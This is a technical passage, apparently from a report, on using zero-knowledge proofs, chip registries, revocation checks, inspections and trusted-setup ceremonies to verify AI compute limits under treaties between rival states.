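To avoid parsing inside the circuit, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues used an ordinary program to split the certificate into fixed text, which is the same in every certificate of that kind, and variable parts such as the serial number and the key. According to their slides, the circuit takes the variable parts as hidden inputs, puts them back into the fixed text and hashes the result. If the operator supplied a different key, the hash would no longer match the signature. The encoding rules allow only one way to write any given contents, so the same bytes cannot have two meanings.

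The method was slow and needed a trusted setup. Frigo and shelat report that it took 31 seconds to prove one RSA signature and 61 to 160 seconds for a complete presentation. A technical report from the standards body ETSI gave a worst case of nine minutes and recommended making the proofs offline, typically once a day.

Its successor, *Anastasia* (Yamamoto, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025), proves a two-level P-256 certificate chain in about 30 seconds on a Google Pixel 9a phone. It makes one proof per certificate and joins them, because proving the whole chain at once would run out of memory. An operator of NVIDIA chips might also need P-384 support and private revocation checks, which the paper lists as future work.

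### Checking each chain once

The parties can check a chip's certificates once, with ordinary software, when the chip joins the registry, and then add its key to the registry's Merkle tree. In each period after that, the operator only has to prove that the key that signed a reading is in the tree.

In the example fleet, checking a separate path for each chip would take 14 hashes per chip, or 140,000 in all. Since the claim covers every chip in the registry, the circuit can instead rebuild the whole tree once, which takes about 20,000 hashes. At roughly 13 milliseconds per SHA-384 block, Google's system would need about five minutes for the rebuild.

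How much this hides depends on who sees the registry. If the verifier has the full list, it already knows which keys signed, because every registered key must sign. Only the counts are then secret, so the circuit can take the keys as public inputs. If the operator also wants to hide which chips it owns, it can prove the certificate chains in zero knowledge at registration and publish only the tree's root. A blinding value in each entry would stop anyone from testing whether a known key is in the tree.

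Registration also limits how long the parties have to trust the manufacturer's signing keys. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes specifications for data-centre hardware, describes a similar arrangement. A data-centre operator issues its own certificate for a chip on delivery and relies on the manufacturer's certificates only at that moment. If someone later steals the manufacturer's signing keys, the certificates the operator has already issued remain trustworthy.

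### Hiding which key signed

In designs B and C the verifier sees which chip made each signature. *ZKAttest* shows how to hide the key without a general circuit. Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram developed the method at Cloudflare so that people could prove they had a genuine security key, without revealing which one, instead of solving a CAPTCHA.

As in Lehmann and Zacharakis's bridge between BBS and ECDSA, the prover publishes the signature's point R and commits to the public key Q and the secret number u = z/x. The hard part is proving that a hidden point equals uR. The prover picks a random number α and commits to the point αR. The verifier flips a coin. On heads, the prover reveals α. On tails, it reveals α − u and proves that the hidden points αR and uR differ by (α − u)R. A prover that hides a wrong point in place of uR can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so it passes one round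 half the time and 128 rounds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

A second proof, a one-out-of-many proof, shows that the committed key is on a public list. Cloudflare's prototype runs in a web browser and takes up to ten seconds to make the whole proof, with no noticeable slowdown for lists of several thousand keys. The verifier takes half a second, but only because it checks about 20 of the 128 rounds, chosen at random. That is enough to keep bots off a website, but a treaty partner would want to check every round. At ten seconds each, proofs for 20,000 readings would take one browser 56 hours, which is feasible for a quarterly report.

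The prototype handles P-256, but Faz-Hernández and colleagues also published a matching curve for P-384, called T-384. Anyone adapting this method or Lehmann and Zacharakis's bridge for NVIDIA's chips would therefore not have to search for one.

ZKAttest hides the key but not the message or R. Because the message is visible, the chip would have to leave its identity out of the reading. Anyone who saw two proofs of the same signature could also link them by R. A design that used ZKAttest would need something like the pseudonyms in direct anonymous attestation to stop a chip from reporting twice. Design A doesn't need them, because its circuit goes through the registry chip by chip.

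### Finding out whether a key is revoked

A manufacturer revokes a certificate when it learns, for example, that somebody has extracted the key. There are several ways to check for this.

NVIDIA runs a service that reports whether a certificate has been revoked, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The service takes a certificate's serial number and returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which is valid for 24 hours in NVIDIA's sample. The operator could fetch the answers itself and prove in zero knowledge that they are all "good", as Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues did for web certificates. With one answer per chip, the proof would have to check 10,000 more signatures. The verifier would learn nothing about individual chips, but NVIDIA would see the serial number of every chip in the fleet, when the operator asked, and from which network address. An operator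 in a country that rivals the United States may not want to give an American company this information every quarter.

If the manufacturer publishes a signed list of all revoked serial numbers, the operator can prove that a chip is unrevoked by showing that its number is not on the list. The operator can download the whole list without revealing which entries matter to it. The parties sort the numbers and build a Merkle tree from them. Suppose the revoked chips are 12, 31, 47 and 80. To prove that chip 40 is not among them, the operator shows inside the proof that 31 and 47 are adjacent entries in the tree and that 40 lies between them. The tree needs a dummy entry at each end to cover numbers below 12 or above 80. Anyone can rebuild the tree from the signed list to check that no entry is missing.

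With 1,000 revoked chips, each proof of absence takes about 20 hashes. The whole fleet would need 200,000 hashes, which would take about 45 minutes on one thread with Google's system. Checking the list itself inside the proof is a poorer choice, because in Bak's tests this added 33% to the cycles for a list with a single entry, and the added cycles grow with the list.

**Accumulators.** An accumulator compresses a set into a single number. The parties give each chip a prime, raise a fixed base to the product of the revoked chips' primes, and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the base is 2, the divisor is 77, and chips 3 and 7 are revoked, the accumulator is the remainder of 2²¹, which is 57. The holder of chip 5 can prove it is not revoked by presenting 53, because 57 × 53⁵ leaves a remainder of 2, the base. With a divisor of 2,048 bits or more, nobody knows a feasible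 way to find such a number for a revoked chip without the divisor's factors, so whoever generated the divisor must have destroyed them. Each chip's proof also has to change whenever the set does. For a fleet of this size, the tree is simpler and fast enough.

If the verifier can see the registry, the parties can openly compare it with the list of revoked chips, so the proof doesn't have to deal with revocation.

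### Which date counts

An operator that could choose the date of the revocation list would pick one from before the revocation. Bak prevents this by making the time of the proof public and, by default, rejecting proofs more than an hour old. But a compute proof covers readings that may be weeks or months old. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues draw a useful distinction between a website's certificate, which must be valid now, and the certificate behind a signed email, which must have been valid when the email was sent.

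A reading's certificate must have been within its validity dates when the chip signed, but its later expiry doesn't matter. A revocation discovered later should still count, because a thief with a stolen key can write any date into a reading. The verifier could therefore fix the revocation list perhaps a week after the operator's deadline for committing to the closing readings, and include the list's root in the claim. A theft that provably happened after the deadline can't have affected the readings.

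If the manufacturer revokes a chip on day 30, the parties should keep it in the claim, because it can keep computing and the operator would otherwise benefit from every revocation. They should count the chip at full speed from the last reading they can trust, which is the last one the operator committed to before the earliest date the key could have been stolen. If that is the opening reading, the chip counts for 1.56×10²² FLOP, its maximum for 90 days. The example operator could have about 1,075 chips counted this way before its total passed the limit.

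This rule gives the manufacturer some power over the operator. A manufacturer based in the verifier's country could revoke 1,100 healthy chips and put an honest operator over the limit. The parties could require evidence for a revocation, such as two validly signed readings showing the same chip's count going down without a restart. They also need a rule for temporary holds, which NVIDIA's verification software reports with a separate warning.

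### The firmware

The proof must also show that the firmware hash in each reading is on the parties' list of approved versions. This takes one lookup per reading in a public table, and the verifier doesn't learn which chip ran which version.

That check is weak on its own, because the firmware writes the hash into the reading, and faulty firmware could write an approved one. The chip's certificate is better evidence. Startup code measures the firmware before running it, and the resulting certificate contains an identifier for what it measured. NVIDIA's software compares this identifier with the attestation report. On the BlueField-3, the two lowest certificates contain SHA-384 hashes, one covering the hardware configuration and first firmware stage, and the other covering the firmware that runs afterwards. The parties can store the certificate's identifier next to the key in the registry,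 so the circuit can check it against both the reading and the approved list.

Because the H100 derives its attestation key partly from its firmware, an update can give the chip a new key that isn't in the registry. The operator could register the chip again after each update. Alternatively, the registry could list the chip's permanent device identity key, and the operator would prove one extra certificate signature per chip, for a total of 10,000 per period. Either way, the chip needs a reading before and after the update, as it does for any restart.

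The Open Compute Project points out that even after a chip gets a new key, going back to its earlier firmware restores the earlier key, and that key's certificate works again. An operator could deliberately reinstall a version with a known counting bug. The parties therefore have to remove that version from the approved list and set a date after which its readings no longer count.

### Stolen keys and false identities

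These checks do not detect misuse of a genuine key. An operator who extracted a chip's key could run the chip at full speed and sign a reading that shows no use. The proof would be valid, and the verifier would never see the forged reading.

Other systems limit the damage from fake participants by capping what each one can contribute. Bak's system, for example, can restrict each certificate to one registered account, so that a person gets one vote. A cap on readings doesn't help here, because a forged reading is too low. Each stolen key can hide up to one chip's maximum for the period, so the operator would need the keys of about 3,570 chips to run the whole fleet at full capacity and appear to be within the limit. Counting every chip as using at least 30% of its maximum would raise that number to about 5,100, but an honest operator's idle chips would also be counted at 30%.

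A dishonest manufacturer could certify a key that exists only in software, so the operator would not need to extract one from a chip. The operator could register that key in place of a real chip's, and the software would report zero usage while the real chip's computation went uncounted. This helps the operator only if the software key replaces a real one, since an additional key would just add another count to the total. The parties therefore have to make sure that each registered key is inside a physical chip.

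A fake chip could be certified without the involvement of the manufacturer's leadership. NVIDIA has several provisioning authorities for each factory that makes the security chips in its network switches, and each authority can certify device identities directly. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues list break-ins at Comodo, DigiNotar and StartCom, which issued website certificates, among the failures of the decade to 2015.

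### More than one root

One remedy is for several parties to certify each chip. The Open Compute Project's draft allows several owners to issue certificates for the same device, each with its own root, and NVIDIA already lets customers add their own chains to the BlueField-3. Two states could inspect a new chip together, challenge it to sign a fresh random number, and each certify its key. The registry would include only keys with both certificates, so a false identity from the manufacturer would not be enough to get a key into the registry.

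The draft also describes chips whose keys depend on a second secret, which the owner can program into fuses when the chip arrives, so a manufacturer that kept a copy of the factory secret could not calculate the key. To protect against a manufacturer and an operator working together, the verifier's inspector would have to supply part of the second secret and keep it hidden from both. The draft does not cover revocation, and several of its sections are still blank.

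A registry may also accept chips from several manufacturers, each with its own root. Bak puts the accepted roots in a Merkle tree so that the proof doesn't reveal which one a certificate comes from. With 16 roots, this takes four more hashes. Hiding the root conceals little if most chips come from one company. In Bak's example, which combines Korean, Estonian and German identity certificates, someone who always guessed Germany would be right 68% of the time.

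More roots don't help if the manufacturer has built a counter that runs slow, because the chip's certificates would all be genuine. They also don't stop an operator from extracting a key after the inspection. For both problems, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't come from the chip's signature, such as power readings. An inspector can also visit a chip, read its counter over the inspector's own cable, and compare the reading with the closing count the operator committed to, allowing for work done since then. The operator would need to open the commitments only for the chips the inspector picks.

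Such visits would catch large frauds quickly. If 3,570 of the 10,000 chips had forged readings, ten randomly chosen chips would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. But an operator could hide an excess of 1% of the limit with about 64 forged readings, and the inspector would then have to visit about 460 chips for a 95% chance of finding one of them.

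## How does the verifier know that no chip was left out?

A total can be added up correctly and still leave out chips. Suppose the example fleet of 10,000 chips ran at 70% of its peak instead of 60%. It would then have performed 1.09×10²⁶ FLOP, over the limit of 10²⁶. If the operator left out 1,000 average chips, the proven total would be 9.8×10²⁵ and would pass, with every signature in the proof genuine. If the operator could choose chips that had run at full speed, it would need to leave out only 570.

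### One pass for every leaf

To prevent this, the proof has to work through the registry instead of a set of readings that the operator picked. Each leaf of the registry's Merkle tree contains a chip's identity, key and model. The circuit makes one pass per leaf:

1. It hashes the leaf and puts the result in its place in the tree.
2. It takes exactly one opening and one closing reading, checks both signatures with the leaf's key, and checks that both readings carry the leaf's chip identity.
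3. It subtracts the opening count from the closing count, multiplies the difference by the factor for that chip model, and adds the result to the running total.

After the last pass, the circuit compares the root of the rebuilt tree with the published root and compares the total with T. If the operator skips or replaces a leaf, the roots don't match. Proving only that every reading comes from some chip in the registry isn't enough, because the 9,000 readings in the first example would pass that test.

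The operator also publishes the number of leaves, which the verifier can compare with the number of chips the operator is known to have bought. The parties should hash this number together with the root, because the root alone does not always determine how many leaves there are. Some Merkle trees with an odd number of entries pair the last one with a copy of itself, so the lists (A, B, C) and (A, B, C, C) have the same root.

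The number of leaves could be right even if the registry lists one chip twice and omits another. The parties can prevent this by sorting the leaves by chip identity and checking that each identity is larger than the one before. If the registry is open, anyone can run this check with ordinary software.

The readings must also be taken on the right dates, which the procedure already ensures. The verifier's nonce prevents the closing readings from being taken early, and the deadline for publishing commitments prevents the opening readings from being taken late.

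### Joining the periods

If each quarterly proof could start from fresh readings, no proof would cover computation done between one quarter's closing reading and the next quarter's opening one. In a ten-day gap, the fleet could perform 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP, or 17% of the limit.

The closing reading of one period therefore has to be the opening reading of the next. Suppose a chip's counter reads 2,000,000,000 units at the start, 11,331,200,000 after one quarter and 20,000,000,000 after two. The two proofs cover 9,331,200,000 and 8,668,800,000 units, which add up to the difference between the first and last readings. The hash that links each proof to the previous one ensures that the closing and opening readings match, without revealing the counts.

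Chips also join and leave the fleet between periods. If the registry is hidden, the operator has to prove that the new tree differs from the old one only by the declared changes. Replacing one leaf takes 28 hashes: 14 to show that the old leaf was in the tree and 14 to compute the new root. If there were 300 changes a quarter, Google's system would take about two minutes each quarter to prove them.

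### Chips that are idle, sold or new

The registry for a period has to include every chip the operator held at any time during it. Some of these chips lack a reading from the start of the period, the end, or both.

| Chip | Opening reading | Closing reading |
|---|---|---|
| Idle throughout | Start of the period | End of the period, with the same count |
| Sold | Start of the period | Handover |
| Bought second-hand | The seller's handover reading | End of the period |
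| New from the factory | The manufacturer's last reading before shipping | End of the period |
| Broken | Start of the period | The last one before the failure |

When a chip is sold, the seller and the buyer use the same reading of its operation counter, so every operation counts toward one of their totals. The buyer learns the chip's lifetime count. New chips start from the manufacturer's reading because an operator could otherwise run them for a month before registering them.

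An idle chip adds nothing to the measured usage, but someone still has to switch it on so that it can sign its reading. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work as idle compute, which makes up 7% of the total in their example disclosure. In the example fleet, that would be 700 chips.

### What to charge for a missing reading

Some chips will fail and never sign a closing reading, so the proof has to assume some usage for them. Assuming the fleet's average would let the operator understate the total. Suppose half the fleet ran at full speed and half at 40%, for an average of 70%. If the operator falsely declared the 5,000 busy chips broken, the proof would count them at 70%, and the total would fall from 1.09×10²⁶ to 8.6×10²⁵ FLOP.

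If a missing reading counts as less than the chip's physical maximum, the operator can lower the total by withholding readings from chips that did more than that amount. A chip that stops reporting therefore counts at its physical maximum, as a revoked chip does, from its last accepted reading until the end of the period or until an inspector confirms that it is dead. In the example, a chip that fails on day 40 adds at most 8.6×10²¹ FLOP for the remaining 50 days.

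An honest operator can be missing a fair number of closing readings and still stay below the limit. At 60% activity, counting an average chip at its maximum for the whole period adds the other 40% of that maximum, or 6.22×10²¹ FLOP, to the total. The example fleet's margin of 6.69×10²⁴ FLOP covers 1,075 such chips. At 50% activity the operator could be missing 2,860 readings, but at 64% only 83.

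Leaving out an idle chip adds more to the counted total than leaving out a busy one, because the idle chip's true count is zero. The operator could leave out only 430 idle chips and stay within the limit, so it would exceed the limit if it left all 700 switched off.

The maximum speed in the registry has to be the fastest the hardware can run, even if the manufacturer advertises a lower speed. If the operator could run chips 10% faster than the registry figure, it could use 1,075 missing chips to hide 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 2% of the limit.

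In the circuit, each leaf has a hidden bit that selects either the chip's measured usage or, if the chip is missing, the maximum. The circuit can add up these bits and publish the number of missing chips without revealing which ones they are. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, suggests an investigation whenever one owner loses a large number of chips.

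The rule also means the verifier doesn't have to decide whether a mismatch was an accident or cheating, because the maximum charge applies either way. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on treaties between rival states, points out that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether a stray particle or a cheat caused it. Treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, while excusing every fault would invite cheating.

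### Resets and restarts

The same charge applies to the gap around a restart that wipes the counter. Suppose a chip signs a reading every hour and crashes on day 80, and its boot count goes from 12 to 13. The proof then uses the opening reading, the last one before the crash, the first one after it, and the closing one. The circuit adds the usage measured before and after the crash to the charge for the gap.

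The circuit also checks that the boot counts are consecutive. If they jump from 12 to 14, the chip had a session without readings, and all the time between the two known sessions counts at the maximum. If the counter goes down while the boot count stays the same, something is wrong with the chip, so the circuit rejects the closing reading and counts the maximum.

With hourly readings and a quick restart, a crash adds about an hour of full-speed use to the operator's total. If every chip crashed once a week, the added use would total less than 1% of the limit. The times in the readings have to be reliable. If the parties don't trust the chip's clock, then every hour the verifier can publish a nonce and the operator can publish commitments.

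The number of readings could reveal which chips crashed. To hide this, the circuit can reserve space in every leaf for four pairs of readings and fill the unused places with dummies. It then checks 80,000 signatures instead of 20,000, which would take about 80 minutes for P-384 at the speed estimated earlier for a Mac.

### Hiding the size of the fleet

A rival can work out how many chips the operator has from the number of leaves. To hide this, the operator could pad the registry with empty leaves to a total of, for example, 16,384, and the verifier would learn only that the fleet has at most that many chips. This padding makes the proof take 64% longer if the circuit does the same work for an empty leaf as for a real one.

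Besides losing time, the verifier can no longer compare the number of leaves with the number of chips sold. If the operator left out 1,000 chips, the registry would just have 1,000 more empty leaves. The verifier also can't tell whether the limit restricts the operator. About 6,430 of the example's chips, running at full speed for 90 days, would only just reach 10²⁶ FLOP. An operator with fewer chips could prove compliance from the size of its fleet, without any counters.

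Inspections can help detect omitted chips. An inspector in the data centre picks chips at random and asks the operator for each one's path to the registry's published root. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips are missing from the registry, 44 random picks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Picking leaves from the registry and asking to see the matching chips works less well, because 39% of the leaves would be empty. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the fleet size only to the inspectors.

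### Chips that no registry lists

All of this assumes that the registry is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of accounting for the use of known data centres from that of establishing that nobody has hidden other data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The proof helps only with the first task, because the verifier doesn't expect signatures from chips that aren't in the registry.

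The number of hidden chips that matters depends on how large a violation the verifier wants to catch. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so 860 hidden H100s at full speed would take the example operator from 60% activity up to the limit. Shavit argues that missing a violation of less than twice the limit may have limited consequences, because a model's error falls at best logarithmically with more compute. To reach twice the limit, the operator would need about 13,700 hidden H100s.

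Shavit proposes a registry of chips that starts at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the sizes used for efficient AI training. Governments would monitor their production lines and track the wafers through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. When a chip reached its final owner, an international body would record its unique number in a directory and update the entry if the owner resold or lost it. Governments would also have to detect any new factory, for example by following sales of the machines that print chips.

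Inspectors would check serial numbers on a random sample of chips and look for tampering. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch any training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 10 million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Manufacturers have since produced about 20 million AI chips, so the same calculation would now give roughly twice as many inspectors.

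The directory would be incomplete at first, because governments may not be able to locate chips sold before it existed. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI treaties, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to an owning company. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

**Comparing sales with chips on site.** The closest thing to a real test of such a registry is NVIDIA's audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). NVIDIA audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000. NVIDIA later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses,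 and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Accounting for one customer's chips took several visits, even with full sales records and a cooperative manufacturer.

Other records can flag suspicious purchases without a visit. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity when Thailand had only a few hundred. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

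Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000, though most are unproven in court. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI puts that share between 10% and 80%. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000.

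An operator could use twice the compute limit with 13,700 hidden H100s, which is only 2% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips. A registry built from sales records would list smuggled chips under the front companies that bought them, and the error would be largest in the country a US verifier would most want to check.

The maximum charge gives owners a reason to keep hold of their chips, because a registered chip that goes missing would add 1.56×10²² FLOP to its owner's total every quarter. This would matter to a large cloud provider but not to a shell company about to dissolve.

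**Location checks.** A trusted server can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is less than 150 kilometres from the server. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports a comparison of five kinds of location check by researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Only physical inspections and these timed signals met all their criteria. In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, the signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

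*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining location checks with a central registry. The combination shows when a registered chip has moved or stopped responding, but a chip that was never registered won't be checked. Coverage is also limited. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence service, which can also verify a chip's location. The service covers just over 100,000 chips.

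**Known buildings.** An operator could also put unregistered chips in a declared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes jointly monitoring the entrances and pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. It rates entrance monitoring as feasible within two years and cites the START nuclear treaty as a precedent.

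Network taps offer a second check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and check that it matches the declared work. Unregistered chips inside could still compute, but the operator would struggle to get the results out unnoticed. The design doesn't cover chips in undeclared buildings.

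**Hidden buildings.** A facility with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, but nobody can be fully confident that there is no hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. At a site with 13,700 H100s, the chips alone would draw about 10 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that hiding chips under the sea is possible but difficult, and that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is much easier.

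Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about the hidden chips and how loyal those people are.

An operator can use rented chips more easily than hidden ones. Grunewald notes that Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips abroad legally, and Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the loopholes in their own scheme. An operator could keep its own fleet below the limit and do the rest of its work on a cloud provider's chips. Those chips would appear in the provider's registry, and the operator's and provider's totals could both stay below the limit. To catch this, the parties would need to record who used the chips as well as who owned them.

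Owners might also declare hidden chips voluntarily if they could then keep using the chips. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, a country may keep running its AI chips as long as supervisors can verify what the chips are doing. For smuggled chips, the verifier's government would probably also have to promise not to seize them or prosecute their owners.

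## Whose setup can rival parties both accept?

Groth16 has the smallest proofs of any general system compared so far, but its trusted setup generates the parameters from secret numbers that somebody must destroy. Anyone who kept them could forge a proof that a fleet stayed below its limit, and the verifier would accept it. Rival states therefore have to agree on who generates the parameters, or choose a system that has no such secret.

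### What the secret can do

A Groth16 proof consists of three curve points, A, B and C. The verifier uses pairings to check that

A × B = α × β + v × γ + C × δ,

where each letter stands for the multiplier hidden inside a point. The setup chooses α, β, γ and δ and publishes the matching points. The verifier calculates v from the public part of the claim, such as the registry's root, the reporting period and the limit T. An operator with valid readings can build A, B and C from the published parameters, and nobody knows a feasible way to do it without them.

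Someone who knows δ can forge a proof without the readings. Suppose numbers wrap around at 11, with α = 3, β = 5, γ = 1, δ = 7 and v = 6. The forger uses the published points for α and β as A and B, so AB cancels αβ in the check and leaves 6 + 7C = 0. C = 7 solves this because 6 + 49 = 55 is a multiple of 11. The limit affects the check only through v, so the same method would forge a proof for a limit of zero.

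A verifier could spot the copied points. But someone who kept all the secret numbers can pick A and B at random and solve for C, producing a result that looks exactly like a genuine proof. The zero-knowledge property depends on this, because it requires that somebody could produce the same messages without the operator's data.

Forgeries of this kind may never be detected. In 2018 the developers of Zcash found that the parameters of their first proof system contained extra values that let anyone who understood the flaw forge proofs and so create coins. Zcash hides transaction amounts, and nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw, according to *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, an article by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems.

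### Two unfinished setups

In early 2026, hackers forged Groth16 proofs against two blockchain projects that had left their setups unfinished. Both used snarkjs, a common software package, which starts with γ and δ equal to 1. Developers are supposed to then run a command that multiplies δ by a random number. Neither project did, so anyone could forge a proof by taking C = −v.

Rekt's *Default Settings*, an article on a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, reports that a thief emptied a privacy pool called Veil Cash around 20 February. The thief made 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether in a single transaction, each with a forged proof, and took about $5,000 in total. A few days later, hackers drained over 99.9% of the tokens held by Foom, a lottery. Rekt counts this as a loss of $2.26 million. zkSecurity values the tokens at about $1.4 to $1.5 million and says two separate groups of well-meaning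 hackers, one led by a member of its staff, took them before a thief could.

zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. It adds that auditors often review a circuit without seeing how the developers deployed it, so an audit could have missed the mistake. Treaty parties can easily avoid this particular one, because anyone can compare the published points for γ and δ. A setup that somebody finished properly while keeping a copy of the secret shows no such sign.

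### Sharing the secret

Many people can generate the parameters together in a **ceremony**, so that nobody has to trust one person. In the toy group, the first contributor picks the secret 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. The next picks 5 and raises the 8 to the fifth power, which leaves 16 when divided by 23. The combined secret is 3 × 5 = 15, which wraps around to 4, and 2⁴ = 16. Neither contributor can calculate the 4 without the other's number. If at least one contributor destroys its number, nobody can recover the combined secret.

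Each contributor also has to prove that it multiplied the previous value by a number it knows. Otherwise the last contributor could discard the earlier contributions and publish parameters whose secret it alone knew.

A Groth16 ceremony has two phases. The first produces the powers of a secret number τ, hidden in curve points, along with some related values. This output can be used for many circuits. The second phase adapts it to one circuit and randomises δ, so that phase has to happen again whenever the circuit changes.

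PLONK, another general proof system, usually commits to polynomials with a method called KZG. KZG needs only the powers of τ, so one universal setup works for every circuit up to a maximum size. A KZG commitment to a polynomial is a curve point that hides the polynomial's value at τ. If τ is 4, the polynomials X + 1 and 2X − 3 both equal 5 at τ, so they have the same commitment. Someone who knows τ can therefore commit to one polynomial and later claim it was the other.

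### Two rivals

Only the verifier loses if a setup lets somebody forge proofs, but the operator's proofs could leak the readings if the parameters are badly formed. In 2017 Matteo Campanelli and three colleagues demonstrated such a leak in a scheme for selling Sudoku solutions for Bitcoin. The buyer generated the parameters, and if the seller didn't check them, a dishonest buyer could learn part of the solution without paying.

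The operator can prevent this by using pairings to check that the parameters are consistent, for example that the published powers of τ are successive powers of one number. If the parameters pass, Groth16 hides the readings even from someone who knows every secret in the setup, because every possible set of readings gives proofs with the same distribution. Cryptographers call this subversion-resistant zero knowledge.

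The verifier can therefore generate all the parameters by itself and the operator can check them, so two rivals don't need a joint ceremony. If a treaty limits both sides, each state generates the parameters for the other's proofs.

This leaves the verifier with a secret that the operator's spies would want to steal before the verifier destroys it. As described earlier, hiding a full-speed fleet required the keys of about 3,570 chips. A single stolen setup secret would let the operator hide the fleet without anyone touching a chip. The verifier can lower the risk by having several of its own agencies contribute to the setup from separate machines, since a thief would need every share.

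With Groth16, the parties would also have to repeat the second phase of the setup whenever the circuit changed, for example to support a new signature scheme or a new layout for the chips' messages. The limit, the conversion factors, the revocation list and the registry's root can all be public inputs, so the parties could update them without changing the circuit.

### Everyone else

A third country that relies on the same proof has less assurance than the verifier. If the verifier made the parameters alone, the third country has to trust that the verifier neither kept the secret nor passed it to the operator. If both rivals contributed, it has to trust at least one of them.

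Public ceremonies reduce this problem by having many people contribute to the setup. Ethereum's 2023 ceremony for KZG commitments drew more than 140,000 contributions, and a user has to believe only that at least one of them was honest. Governments that distrust each other may find such a ceremony harder to arrange. Frigo and shelat faced a similar situation with identity cards, which many separate authorities issue. They considered a common ceremony for all of them "highly impractical and unlikely", so they chose a system without a setup.

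States that join later are in the weakest position. Under a universal setup, a new member can multiply its own secret into the existing parameters and then trust new proofs, but it has no assurance about proofs made before it joined. With Groth16, it would have to contribute to both phases, because anyone who kept the first phase's secrets can forge proofs regardless of the second phase. Every circuit would need a new second phase each time a state joined.

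### Systems with nothing to destroy

Bulletproofs have no secret in their setup, but they do depend on a long list of fixed curve points. A proof covering 512 numbers of 64 bits uses about 65,000 of them. Anyone who knew how some of these points were related, for example that one was 8 times another, might be able to prove that a number is in range when it isn't. As with the point H, the parties can rule this out by hashing a public phrase together with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to get each point. The verifier can regenerate the whole list and compare. Trying many phrases wouldn't help a dishonest party, because it still wouldn't know how the resulting points were related.

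Ligero needs no setup, and neither do STARKs, the hash-based proofs that many zkVMs produce, according to OtterSec (2026). Spartan, another general proof system, can use any of several commitment schemes, so whether it needs a setup depends on the scheme. Setty's BinarySpartan uses a scheme that needs none.

A zkVM can also introduce a trusted setup at the last step. Hash-based proofs are large, so some developers shrink them by making a Groth16 proof that the large proof is valid. An operator or verifier who could forge the Groth16 proof wouldn't need a valid large one. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked zkVM developers to avoid such wrappers where they rely on trusted setups, and to still keep proofs under 300 KiB.

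### The conjecture behind hash-based proofs

Many hash-based systems need no setup, but their advertised security still relied on an unproved mathematical claim. As in Ligero, the operator uses a Reed–Solomon error-correcting code to extend its data along a polynomial into a longer list, and the verifier opens random places in that list. The verifier must reject any list that differs in many places from the values of every valid polynomial.

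The number of places the prover must open depends on what fraction of a bad list must be wrong. Suppose the list is four times as long as the data. If every list the verifier must reject is wrong in at least half its places, each opening misses the fault at most half the time, and 128 openings reduce the chance of missing it to at most one in 2¹²⁸. If such lists were always wrong in at least three quarters of their places, 64 openings would be enough. The proof would then be about half as long, since it consists mostly of openings.

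To save work, the verifier tests one random combination of many lists instead of testing each list. Suppose two lists should each repeat a single number, but the operator supplies (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1). The verifier picks a random z from a field of 23 elements and checks the first list plus z times the second. If z = 1, the result is (5, 5, 5, 5), which passes. For every other z, all four entries differ, so the operator has a 1 in 23 chance of passing.

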